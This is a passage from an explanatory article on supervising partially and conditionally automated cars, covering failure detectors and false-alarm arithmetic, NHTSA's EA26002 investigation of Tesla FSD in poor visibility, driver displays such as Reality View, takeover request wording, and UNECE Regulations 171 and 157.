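A car can also learn from drivers' past interventions, which makers can collect in huge numbers. For *BATON* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues assembled 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people, including 1,793 takeovers, nearly all from one configuration of driver assistance. Models given the driver's own inputs relied largely on them to detect the start of a takeover. When the models had only data from before the driver acted, without those inputs, they all did little better than guessing from how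 common takeovers are.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the remaining signals contain little advance information, so a larger model probably wouldn't help. Because a driver may take over for an upcoming exit or just because they feel like driving, this result doesn't show that the software's failures are as hard to predict as takeovers. For the same reason, takeovers are poor training labels unless someone sorts them by cause. Takeovers also leave out failures that no driver corrected, such as a silent failure that happened to end harmlessly.

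Any predictor of this kind learns the weaknesses of one version of the driving software. After an update, it may keep warning about faults that have been fixed and miss new ones, so makers need to retrain or at least retest it with each release.

Monitors can also fail because they check only whether the next movement is safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes simulated highway tests with deliberately faulty high-level commands. Conventional safety checks did not detect the faults. Cars completed more trips with a monitor that predicted where each command would lead and rejected those that led nowhere useful. The closed lane presents the same problem, because following the painted lines is safe at every moment until the cones have blocked the way out.

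### When two systems disagree

In *Arguing Machines* (2019), Fridman and colleagues at MIT paired Tesla's Autopilot with a separately trained network that steered from camera images. They treated a large difference between the two systems' steering as a sign that the driver should pay attention. The method needs no access to the inside of either system, and it predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators had judged challenging. Autopilot has changed greatly since then, so this figure does not describe current versions.

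The two systems may make the same errors, which would weaken this method. If each misreads one closure in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will misread the same closure once in a million. But if the second system also misreads one in ten of the closures that the first misreads, both will misread one closure in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Two networks trained on similar images from the same camera are likely to share errors like this.

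A vision-language model, which can describe an image in words, might make a more independent second system. It could report cones across the lane while the driving model planned to carry on. Wang and colleagues tested such models without training them for the task, but their benchmark concerns drivers' takeovers, so it can't show whether the models would catch a driving model's mistakes. A vision-language model might be too slow at motorway speed, and its descriptions can be confidently wrong too.

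### A hundred false alarms for each true one

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if failures are rare enough. Suppose one minute in 10,000 needs the driver's help. A detector catches 90% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the rest. For every 10,000 minutes:

- true alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- false alarms for each true one: 100 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 111

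When this detector sounds, the chance that the driver is needed is below 1%. ROC-AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it compares one moment before a failure with one ordinary moment, regardless of how much more common ordinary moments are. A monitor with a ROC-AUC of 0.92 could therefore still be unusable in a car.

The maker can raise the threshold, which removes false alarms but also some true ones. The next table shows a hypothetical detector at three thresholds over ten years. The owner drives 12,000 miles a year at an average of 40 mph, which comes to 180,000 minutes. The car needs help in 18 of them.

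| Threshold | True alarms | Missed | False alarms | False for each true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 2 | 1,800 | 111 |
| Medium | 13 | 5 | 180 | 14 |
| High | 7 | 11 | 18 | 2.5 |

The low threshold catches more of the dangerous minutes than the other settings, but it also gives a false alarm about every second day, so the owner may soon stop looking up. The number of useful alarms is the number of true alarms multiplied by the share that the driver heeds. If drivers heed every alarm at the medium setting, the low setting is better only if they heed more than about four in five of its alarms, despite hearing ten times as many false ones. Drivers take alarms more seriously at the high setting, but it misses most of the dangerous minutes, and the lack of alarms may encourage them to stop watching.

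False alarms do more harm when the car acts on them. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers have complained that overpass shadows and guardrails on curves set off automatic emergency braking. An investigation into certain Freightliner trucks began with 18 complaints that the trucks braked with no obstacle present, in some cases stopping completely in their lane. Such false alarms give a manufacturer good reason to make the detector less sensitive, but the detector will then miss more real obstacles.

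### Waiting longer and responding by degrees

A car can reduce false alarms by observing for longer. Suppose the detector from the first calculation takes a reading every second and the car alerts the driver only after three positive readings in a row. If the readings were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 1% to one in a million, and the detector would still catch 73% of the real cases. But a shadow that causes a false positive will probably cause another a second later. If half the false positives lasted for all three readings, the driver would still get about 69 false alarms for each true one.

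The wait also takes two seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 60 metres. That delay is acceptable when fog has been thickening for a minute, but it is often too long when a patrol car has just come into view.

Knowing where the car is can help more. If a car needs help in one of every 100 minutes it spends in roadworks, the same detector gives about 1.1 false alarms there for each true one. A car could use a lower alarm threshold where its map or cameras indicate roadworks than it does elsewhere. This works only for dangers that come with such a clue.

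The car can also respond in stages, because a weak sign that it needs help may justify a small precaution. In the ten-year example, it could slow down a little and increase its following distance at the low threshold, about every second day, and issue an urgent alert only at the high threshold, about twice a year. The driver would tolerate many more errors in these precautions than in the alerts. Slowing down also lengthens the time budget, so it helps even if the driver has noticed nothing. The precautions still have to be mild and consistent, or the car becomes harder to predict.

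### Tesla and investigation EA26002

A US investigation shows what happens when this kind of detection is late or absent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, is examining the "degradation detection" in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. This system is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver in time. Tesla introduced it in mid-2021, when it began dropping radar to rely on cameras alone.

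NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the case was then based on nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the agency was examining six more that might be related.

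In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of the same kind, in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving software and the monitor thus failed together, leaving the driver without a timely warning.

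Tesla has changed the system at least once. It began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA wrote in its closing summary of the first phase that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

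According to the same summary, Tesla announced "direct photon-counting" in April 2025 and claimed that it eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. If that is true, the car would have less need to detect glare, but a camera still can't count light that fog or dust has blocked.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter distinguishes conditions that the car can clear, with wipers, headlights or an exposure adjustment, from those it can't. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue an alert. The agency also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. It suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene.

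Several of NHTSA's questions concern the tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms. The agency asks for the confidence threshold for each alert and the counts of true and false positives and negatives. It asks about every change since April 2023 that reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether any of them made the system miss more real cases. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver watching the road is more likely to miss the new version. The letter gives no reason for the change, though Tesla may have wanted to spare drivers a warning that sounded too often.

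Nine crashes can't show how often the detector fails, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many times it worked. There may also have been more than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), which appears to be the latest step in the public file, gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those on false positives, driver alerts and the details of each crash. An engineering analysis is required before the agency can seek a recall, as Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) explains, but it is not a finding that the cars are defective. The improvements listed for version 15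 include speed handling in bad weather but not degradation detection. If no warning appears, an owner driving into fog therefore can't tell whether the cameras can see well enough or the detector has missed the fog.

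## How a car can show the driver that help will be needed

A good design has to help the driver whether or not the car detects fog. A car that detects fog has to warn a driver who may be looking elsewhere. If the car misses the fog, its display may still offer a clue, for example by showing an empty road where the driver can see a lorry's tail lights.

### Four messages at the closed lane

A car can show its driver what it detects, what it plans to do, how certain it is, and what the driver should do. A single screen often combines these messages, though each can fail in a different way. The table shows how each applies to the closed lane at night.

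| Message | Example | If the software has missed the patrol car |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Boxes around the cones and the patrol car | No box where the driver can see a car |
| Intent | A line along the planned path | The line runs through the patrol car |
| Confidence | A gauge that drops near the cones | The gauge may stay high |
| Instruction | "Lane closed, take over" | Comes only if something else, such as the cones, triggers it |

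Displays that show what the car detects and plans to do can let the driver act before any takeover request, because the driver can compare them with the road and notice a mismatch, such as a missing box around an object. A confidence gauge or an instruction helps only if the car has detected a problem. However, the driver has to be watching to notice a mismatch, while a spoken instruction to take over can reach a driver who is looking elsewhere.

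Even an attentive driver needs time to interpret a missing box. If the car normally draws a box around a stationary vehicle at 150 metres, the driver can't learn anything from a missing box until the car is that close. At 108 km/h, the driver then has 86 metres, or 2.9 seconds, before the last point at which hard braking would stop the car in time. A box also doesn't mean that the car will brake, as Cummings and colleagues' trials with an orange cone showed.

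A line showing the planned path can also reveal the problem late. At this speed, a line covering the next three seconds is 90 metres long, so when it first reaches the patrol car, the driver has 0.9 seconds left to start braking. A five-second line leaves 2.9 seconds. The driver also can't tell from the line alone whether the car is set to stop behind the patrol car or drive into it, since the line runs straight along the lane in both cases. The display has to show the planned speed too, for example by marking the stopping point.

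An instruction to take over could come earliest, because the car can give it before the software detects a mistake. A maker could program the car to give this instruction whenever it detects cones across the lane or its map shows a closure, even if the software calculates that it can handle the situation. This would cause some needless takeovers, but the driver wouldn't have to interpret anything. Under conditional automation, the driver may be watching a film, and an instruction with a sound is the only one of the four messages they are likely to notice.

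### Marking a silent failure on the windscreen

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested displays of perception and intent during silent failures. The 48 participants, aged 23 to 42 and familiar with driver assistance, used a simulated Level 2 car with a head-up display, which places graphics over the driver's view of the road. Each participant had one of four versions:

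- no extra graphics
- coloured boxes and labels on the objects that the car had detected
- a green line for the next three to five seconds of travel, with a shaded stopping zone
- both the boxes and the line

Some participants drove by day and others at night. Each met six silent failures, in which the car made no takeover request. Three of the hazards were in plain view, including roadworks straight ahead. The other three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car, where the car was visible from about 70 metres. To simulate a failure, the researchers left out the hazard's box, ran the planned path through the hazard, or did both.

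The boxes improved situation awareness the most, meaning a driver's grasp of what is nearby and what will happen next, while the line increased trust the most. Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers indirectly, by improving awareness. This is plausible, but participants rated their own awareness, and those who had just taken over well might have rated it higher.

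The gain in trust is less clearly a benefit. These drivers were supervising a car that failed six times without warning, so a display that made them trust the car more could have led them to rely on it more than they should. But a driver could reasonably trust the line to show where the car was going and still distrust the car, so the effect on reliance depends on which of these the drivers trusted.

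The researchers also put a clue to each simulated failure in the graphics. A real car may draw a correct box and a sensible path and then fail to follow the path. Participants who meet six failures in one session can learn to check for missing boxes, but an owner might check for months without finding one and then stop looking. The experiment had about 12 people for each display, so it can't measure differences between the displays very precisely.

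The head-up display made the comparison easy because the box was supposed to appear over the object itself. With a central screen, the driver has to look from the road to the screen and back. At 108 km/h, the car travels 30 metres during a one-second glance. The driver in the earlier time budget spent 1.5 seconds waiting to see whether the car would slow. If the driver could tell this from a one-second glance at the screen, that would save half a second, but a confusing screen would save no time.

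### Showing limits and uncertainty

A car can more easily show the limits of adaptive cruise control, because some of them depend on quantities that the car measures. In *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible* (2007), Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee tested a display that continuously showed the gap to the vehicle ahead, the closing speed and the time to collision. In simulated traffic, drivers with the display were more likely to switch the system off before it reached its limit. They also braked sooner and more consistently when a situation required harder braking than the system could provide. Seppelt and Lee argued further for continuous feedback in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* (2019).

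A display like this gives the driver early notice by showing the situation as it approaches the limit. At the closed lane, it would work only if the car had detected the patrol car and was measuring the distance to it. If the sensors had missed the patrol car, the display would show a clear road.

In *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed some drivers in a simulator a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a collision than drivers without the symbol. They also knew more about the system's fallibility and trusted the system more.

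In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs* (2013), Helldin and colleagues had 59 drivers use a simulated automated car in snow. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could drive itself. On average, this group took over faster when necessary, but trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road ahead.

Takeovers improved in both experiments, but trust rose in one and fell in the other, so a trust rating is a poor measure of how good a display is. The time drivers spend looking away is also ambiguous. They may be using the display sensibly if they look away when the car can cope and look back when it can't. But the same habit would be dangerous if the car were wrongly confident and the gauge stayed high as the car approached the patrol car.

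An example with invented figures shows how reliably the gauge has to warn of failures. Suppose drivers without a gauge catch 85% of failures. Drivers with one catch 95% of the failures that follow a drop in the gauge but only 60% of the rest, because they look away when the reading is high. The gauge then helps overall only if it drops before more than about 71% of failures.

| Failures preceded by a drop | Caught after a drop | Caught with the gauge still high | Total caught |
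|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| 60 of 100 | 57 | 24 | 81 |

On these figures, the gauge makes the driver safer only if it drops before more than about 71% of failures. Experimenters can ensure this in a simulator, but a carmaker has to rely on monitors that miss some failures and raise many false alarms.

In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze and colleagues (2019) displayed the automation's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat and a number while people in a simulator did a visual search task. The display helped people adjust their trust and take over more safely, and they could match their monitoring to the automation's uncertainty. But it also increased their workload and interfered with the search task. That interference may be worthwhile if it brings a driver's attention back before a hazard. Under partial automation, though, the driver should already be watching the road,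 and a display that needs frequent reading takes attention away from it.

With a message such as "lane markings unclear", the driver knows where to look and can check the message against the road. A confidence gauge reading of 70% doesn't identify the problem, such as traffic cones, or how to respond to it. An end-to-end system may not be able to identify the cause, and the car can then accurately show only that its confidence has fallen.

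### Wording a takeover request

When a car requests a takeover, it can give the driver a general alarm or more specific information. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects response times and whether the benefit remains when the driver is distracted.

The 45 participants, whose average age was 23, watched videos of a car on an empty four-lane road. A cue appeared for three-quarters of a second. An informative cue showed whether the coming task would concern speed or lane, while an uninformative cue showed only that a task was coming. A sign then showed the required speed or lane, and the participant pressed one of two buttons, for example to move left. In half the trials, the participant first had to judge whether a string of letters was a real word, as a stand-in for something like a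 phone call.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Average response after an informative cue | 585 ms |
| Average response after an uninformative cue | 628 ms |
| Benefit of an informative cue without an interruption | 50 ms |
| Benefit after an interruption | 37 ms |

Informative cues had no significant effect on errors, which were below 1% after either cue. Their effect on response times was real in the laboratory but would be tiny on a motorway. They shortened the average response by 43 milliseconds, in which a car at 108 km/h travels about 1.3 metres. The interruption reduced this benefit by 13 milliseconds, or about 40 centimetres.

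The task also left out most of what makes a takeover difficult, such as finding a hazard, putting hands on the wheel and checking for traffic. A message that helped a driver find the patrol car could save much more than 43 milliseconds. Berger and colleagues point out that real distractions are less predictable and that a driver may never have practised a takeover, whereas each participant completed 240 trials. They recommend informative requests and suggest that cars block incoming calls during a takeover. Both measures are cheap and sensible, but this experiment doesn't show that either prevents crashes.

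A specific message can also prepare the driver for the wrong action, for example if the car says "Steer left" when a lorry is in the left lane. "Lane closed ahead" leaves the driver to choose what to do, which takes longer but is safer when the car can't reliably detect what is beside it. Matsuo and colleagues named the trigger of each request and found that this did little to help with silent failures, in which the car gives no warning.

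### Reality View and what the car has missed

Tesla's Reality View shows what the car detects and its planned actions in a single animated display. The driver sees the car as if from a drone, on a realistic, computer-generated street. According to TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update*, pins, blue lines and arrows mark the planned actions.

Tesla's older display drew objects that the network had recognised. Auto.cz's *Tesla ukazuje, co její jízdní asistent plánuje udělat* reports that a separate neural model with about a billion parameters generates the new picture, using the same camera data as the driving network and basing each frame on the previous one. Elon Musk, quoted by Teslarati, described it as a much smaller version of the model that Tesla uses to generate synthetic driving scenes. In the car, it works from the recent output of the vision encoder. The picture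 and the steering thus share their early processing but not the later stages, so the picture can differ from what the car does.

| Patrol car in the picture? | Driving network | Likely conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Responds to it | "The car has seen it" | Correct |
| Yes | Ignores it | "The car has seen it" | Dangerous reassurance |
| No | Responds to it | "The car has missed it" | Needless takeover |
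| No | Ignores it | "The car has missed it" | Useful warning |

A more realistic picture makes the problem in the second row worse, because the generator could draw the patrol car in full detail from the camera images even if the driving network gives it no weight. A crude display that shows only recognised objects would be more informative here. If the patrol car were missing from it, the driver would know that the system had not recognised the car.

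Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View'* (2026) quotes a post by an owner delighted that version 15 "can see chain link fence and power lines". The owner had seen them in the picture, which doesn't show whether they affect what the driving network does. Auto.cz gives the examples of a pedestrian crossing and a reflection in a shop window. Jalopnik reports that even Tesla owners admit they are confused about which objects the car detects.

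Other coverage encourages the mistaken reading. BGR's *Tesla's New Feature Gives You A Virtual Reality View Of Your Car* suggests that the view can help owners understand how the car perceives its surroundings. According to TechRadar, the main aim is to give drivers confidence that the car is "seeing" the world correctly. The view may well give drivers that confidence, but it can't show that the confidence is justified.

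Markings that show the car's plan are more useful. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes an arrow that shows which roundabout exit the car will take, so the driver can intervene before the car turns. In an early drive that the article reports, the display showed Sawyer Merritt which parking space the car had chosen, but tapping another one did nothing. To change it, he had to switch to manual driving, select the space he wanted and turn the system back on.

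The picture also lags behind what is happening on the road. Auto.cz puts the delay at a fraction of a second and TechRadar at about one second, and Musk expects to cut it by roughly 35%. A car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres during a one-second delay, or about 20 metres if the delay is cut as Musk expects. This hardly matters when choosing a parking space, but it is a serious handicap when a patrol car has just come into view.

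A smaller change in version 15 may make it harder for drivers to tell what the car is about to do. The turn signals are now quieter and fade out after a few clicks, according to the release notes in Teslarati. A supervising driver who hears the clicking knows that the car is about to move sideways without having to look at a screen.

No independent test of Reality View's effect on supervision seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The available accounts are Tesla's statements, reviews of short drives and criticism based partly on owners' videos. None includes data on how long drivers look at the screen or whether they intervene sooner.

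A useful test would place a soft dummy vehicle behind cones on a closed track. Some drivers would use Reality View, others would use the old display, and a third group would watch only the road. The test would need to include cases in which the picture shows the obstacle but the driving network doesn't respond to it. Testers would need to record both missed and needless interventions. Asking drivers whether the picture helped wouldn't be enough, because it could wrongly reassure them.

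### Questions, answers and time

Speech has an advantage over screens because drivers can listen while watching the road. A car that talks can also ask questions, but the replies are hard to interpret. For instance, the driver who says "I'm ready" in Feng's roadworks example might only be complying with the car's prompt.

Feng adds that the car's prompt helps produce the behaviour it is meant to measure. A driver who looks at the blocked lane because the car said "look ahead" may not have noticed anything, whereas one who looks there unprompted probably has. The camera records the same gaze in both cases, so a model trained to judge readiness from unprompted glances might overestimate it after a prompt.

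A follow-up such as "Which lane is open?" would give better evidence that the driver understands, but it might take two seconds to ask, one and a half to consider and one to answer, or 4.5 seconds in total. At 108 km/h the car travels 135 metres in that time. If the patrol car comes into view at 200 metres, those 4.5 seconds are the whole time budget for braking. Even with ten seconds' notice under conditional automation, the exchange would leave only 5.5 seconds for the takeover.

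For Feng, a question is worthwhile only if its benefit to the driving decision outweighs the attention and time it takes. A question is therefore wasted if the car would do the same thing whatever the answer. If the car must hand over because it can neither handle the closure nor stop safely, asking whether the driver is ready only delays the driver. If it could pull onto the hard shoulder instead, "not yet" would be a useful answer. The car also has to drive safely while it waits, and to have a plan in case the driver doesn't answer or there is a misunderstanding.

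Feng's paper is an analysis rather than an experiment, and the research it reviews doesn't establish whether conversation helps. On a test track, talking to a conversational agent changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but the reported analysis doesn't establish whether they took over better. In another experiment, people rated takeover information more favourably without becoming measurably more aware of the situation. In research on negotiating with an automated car, passengers gave favourable ratings but also tried to get round the car's refusal to speed.

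Records from cars on the road could also make prompts look more effective than they are, because a car may mainly prompt drivers who are in easy situations or who usually respond. Feng recommends randomised simulator comparisons of different messages and timings, including no prompt at all.

A car can limit the distraction of questioning drivers by asking only when they have nothing urgent to do. In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) asked 20 people in a simulator about their trust, workload and sense of risk, but only when the car had stopped at a sign or a red light. They used a computer model to predict from these answers, and from records of when each person used the automation, whether that person would keep using it. The simulated car never made an error, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's estimates help drivers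 take over. Cars also rarely stop on motorways, so there would be few chances to ask.

### MILD, a mediator for Level 2

*MILD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more developed proposal for a car that advises its driver. It places language models, which don't steer or brake, between the driver and a Level 2 system. One model uses camera images of the driver and the road to write a structured summary. Another combines the summary with traffic rules, the vehicle's limits and the driver's preferences, then suggests a warning, a longer following gap or a different cabin temperature.

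The summary covers ten seconds of video and refreshes every two seconds. In 95% of cases, the system then needed no more than 1.54 seconds to compute. The response to a hazard that appeared just after a refresh could therefore take about 3.5 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h would travel 106 metres. For this reason, the researchers intend MILD for slower advice and leave emergencies to the driving system. MILD might help a driver prepare for a closure two kilometres ahead that is already in the car's data, but not for a patrol car that has just come into view.

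Twenty drivers rated MILD's suggestions for recorded scenes. The advantage of watching both the driver and the road was clearest when both needed attention. In those scenes, the suggestions scored 4.8 out of 5 for adequacy with both camera views, 3.2 without the view of the driver and 3.0 without the view of the road. This is good evidence that people prefer advice based on both views, but it doesn't show that the advice would make anyone drive more safely, because the drivers didn't have to act on it.

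MILD also scored well on an automatic measure of whether its suggestions addressed the important hazards. But the list of hazards came from the system's own perception summary. If the summary had missed the patrol car, a suggestion that ignored the car would not have lowered the score. The measure therefore tests how MILD responds to hazards it has found, and can't reveal a silent failure.

Tailoring alerts to a driver's preferences raises another problem. In one example, MILD suppressed both audio and repeated alerts for an anxious, highly noise-sensitive driver who was parking in dense traffic. That may suit a car park, but a carmaker would have to exempt urgent warnings from such preferences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tests on recorded scenes can't capture how drivers adapt to the advice, and call for simulator and road studies.

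### Design rules and where they fail

The evidence supports some rules better than others, and each has conditions under which it stops working.

| Rule | Basis | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Mark detected objects and the planned path on the driver's view of the road | Simulator test of silent failures | The driver isn't looking, or the graphics don't match what the driving network uses |
| Show a measurable limit continuously as the car approaches it | Simulator tests of cruise control | The sensors have missed the object |
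| Show changes in uncertainty and, if possible, their cause | Several simulator experiments | The system is confidently wrong, or drivers treat high confidence as permission to look away |
| Give specific information in a takeover request and block phone calls | Small gains in a button-pressing task | The information is wrong, or takes too long to hear |
| Tell the driver to take over at recognisable trouble spots | Reasoning from the time budget, not a display experiment | The car doesn't recognise the spot, or needless instructions teach drivers to ignore it |
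| Ask a question only if the answer could change what the car does | Feng's analysis, not yet an experiment | The exchange takes longer than expected, or a confident answer hides confusion |

The car may not have time to follow all of these rules, so the time remaining should determine which ones it follows. A minute before a known closure, the car can explain the problem and even ask the driver a question. With ten seconds left, a sound and a short message such as "lane closed, take over" are more suitable. With less than five seconds left, a car that has detected the patrol car should sound an alarm and already be braking.

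## Restricting use and dividing responsibility

An alarm helps only if the car has detected a problem and the driver still has time to act. Manufacturers can also make drivers guess less often, for example by blocking the system where it performs poorly or stopping the car when the driver doesn't respond. Some failures will remain, which raises the question of who should be responsible for them.

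### Switching off outside the boundary

A car that can check whether it is inside the ODD can also prevent the system from turning on outside it. In the 2022 interviews, Tesla drivers described using Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it. Blocking activation on those roads would have prevented this, whatever the drivers believed. The effect on the rest of their driving is less certain, because they might take the system turning on as proof that the road is safe for it.

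The US National Transportation Safety Board has recommended since 2017 that makers restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for. It first did so after investigating a fatal crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the highway. In 2020, after a very similar crash, the board reported Tesla's view that such limits don't apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. That fits the driver's role at Level 2, but it leaves the decision to drivers, who know less about the software than its makers do.

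Many countries, including those of the European Union, apply vehicle rules from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). For partial automation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires the manufacturer to declare the system's boundaries, which correspond roughly to the ODD. If the car detects that it is outside them, the system must not activate or, if already active, must go into standby and notify the driver. When the car detects that a boundary is approaching, it must notify the driver "with appropriate lead time".

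These rules give the maker a lot of discretion. The system only has to "aim to" detect its boundaries, a phrase that UNECE reserves for things that may not always be achievable. A maker may declare a boundary that the car can't detect, if the maker convinces the approval authority that this doesn't affect safety. Because makers choose the boundaries, a maker that declares few has little to enforce.

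The maker has to send the authority a form that lists road events, including a temporary lane ending and a long-term construction zone, which would cover the closed lane. For each event, the maker states whether the system can't respond, responds on detecting it, or gives an early warning. Drivers get a free, plain-language explanation of the system's boundaries, though UNECE concedes that no regulation can guarantee that they read or understand it.

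A simple boundary, such as "motorways only, and the driver takes over at every lane closure", is easier to remember and can stay the same through many updates. But it also leaves some of the car's abilities unused, which may reduce safety. Suppose again that drivers miss 1 in 100 of the takeovers they expect and 1 in 5 of the failures that surprise them. The rule is then safer if the system would otherwise fail silently at more than 5% of closures. If it would fail at only one closure in 1,000, the rule causes far more missed takeovers than it prevents. The case for the rule is stronger if the car stops safely whenever the driver misses an expected takeover.

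### What driver monitoring can catch

Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. The table shows the latest times UNECE allows for the car to respond when a driver looks away and doesn't look back, though manufacturers may set earlier ones.

| Time since looking away | What the car must have done | Distance covered at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Asked the driver to look at the road | 150 m |
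| 8 s | Made the request more intense, with sound or vibration | 240 m |
| 13 s | Told the driver to take control immediately | 390 m |
| 18 s | Begun a safe stop | 540 m |

This sequence could save someone who falls asleep on an empty motorway, but it does much less for a driver who looks down just as the patrol car comes into view 200 metres ahead. The first request may come with only 50 metres left, and the driver's car needs 64 metres to stop.

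Drivers can also satisfy the monitor without supervising. A fifth-of-a-second look at the road may count as renewed attention, although makers must have a way to deal with repeated short glances away. UNECE also notes that the monitoring can't directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged in driving. A driver who studies a dashboard display counts as looking away, even if the display is meant to help with supervision, because the regulation doesn't treat the dashboard as relevant to driving.

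The best evidence on this point is the Volvo test-track experiment, in which reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road but did not correct their belief that the car would act.

Tesla interprets its own data more favourably, as a sign that drivers are highly attentive. Its *Article 39*, the evidence it published to support European approval, covers 513 million lane changes that the system made in North America. In the seven seconds before each lane change, drivers received a warning from the driver monitoring in 2.5% of cases and a request to look at the road in 0.6%. But 0.6% is about three million lane changes, and the absence of a warning doesn't show that the driver was watching. A less strict monitor would improve the figures by issuing fewer warnings, even if drivers behaved the same.

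That matters because version 15 made monitoring less strict in the profiles that drive faster. Higher speed is a reason for stricter monitoring. At 130 km/h a car covers about 180 metres in five seconds and needs 93 metres to brake to a stop, compared with 150 and 64 metres at 108 km/h. According to the release notes in Teslarati, the same update improves monitoring by letting the camera monitor more drivers who wear hats or sunglasses. Reducing warnings is also reasonable in principle, since people who get too many may ignore them or look for ways to defeat the monitor. The notes don't include the new thresholds or any evidence of how drivers respond to them.

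### Shared steering and safe stops

Some cars switch off steering assistance when the driver turns the wheel. A driver who wants to move slightly away from a row of cones must then either leave the car alone or take over the steering completely. A car can instead yield to the driver's steering and keep assisting, so that drivers can make small corrections without losing the assistance and have more reason to keep their hands on the wheel.

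UNECE allows the system to stay active while the driver steers, provided the driver's input has priority. Overriding the system must take no more than 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift five kilograms. The system may also allow small corrections, such as steering round a pothole. After the driver brakes, speed control must not resume without a separate action. The paragraph on steering sets no such condition, so a car could start steering again while its driver is still passing a closure, as the simulated Volkswagen-style system described earlier could. The car therefore needs to give a clear signal, such as a sound or a vibration, when it starts to steer again.

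Little evidence shows that shared steering changes how drivers behave. *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Fridman, 2019) describes a prototype in which driver and car pass control back and forth by voice and by force on the steering wheel. The paper demonstrates that this can work mechanically, but does not compare how drivers behave with and without it.

A safe stop has the advantage of not depending on a change in the driver's behaviour. Regulation 171 requires the car to stop itself if the driver doesn't respond to the warnings. On a motorway, a car that can propose or start its own lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane, where that is possible and safe. After more than one such stop on a trip, the system must stay off until the car is next started. However, stopping in a live lane at night is itself hazardous, and the function doesn't help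 in a silent failure if the driver looks attentive. Manufacturers must report the number of these stops to the authority every year, which could eventually show how often drivers stop responding altogether.

### Handover under Regulations 157 and 171

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers conditional automation that keeps the car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Under this regulation, unlike Regulation 171, the system does the driving and must "manage all situations including failures".

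| | Regulation 171 (partial automation) | Regulation 157 (conditional automation) |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The driver, with assistance | The system, until the driver resumes control |
| Where | Within boundaries that the maker declares | Roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between directions, at up to 130 km/h |
| Roadworks | The maker declares what the system can do | May be an unplanned event that requires a takeover request |
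| Attention | The driver must watch the road throughout | The driver must be available to take over |
| No response from the driver | Warnings, then a safe stop | A manoeuvre that minimises risk, normally after about ten seconds |

A car approved under Regulation 157 would first have to handle the cones at the closed lane itself. UNECE lists road construction and enforcement vehicles among the events manufacturers should assume are very likely. The car must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any operating speed. When it issues a takeover request, it must blank any built-in screen the driver was using for something else.

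Much of this depends on the car detecting the closure, because Level 3 systems can still fail silently. The difference is in what the rules expect of the person. In Great Britain, a vehicle is driving itself if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Cars approved under Regulation 157 for British roads should normally qualify.

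Mercedes-Benz received German approval under this regulation in 2021, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and planned to sell the system in its S-Class from 2022. Makers can withdraw an approved feature, so the availability of Level 3 cars in December 2026 may depend on the model year and country.

### Whether a learned system can have a boundary

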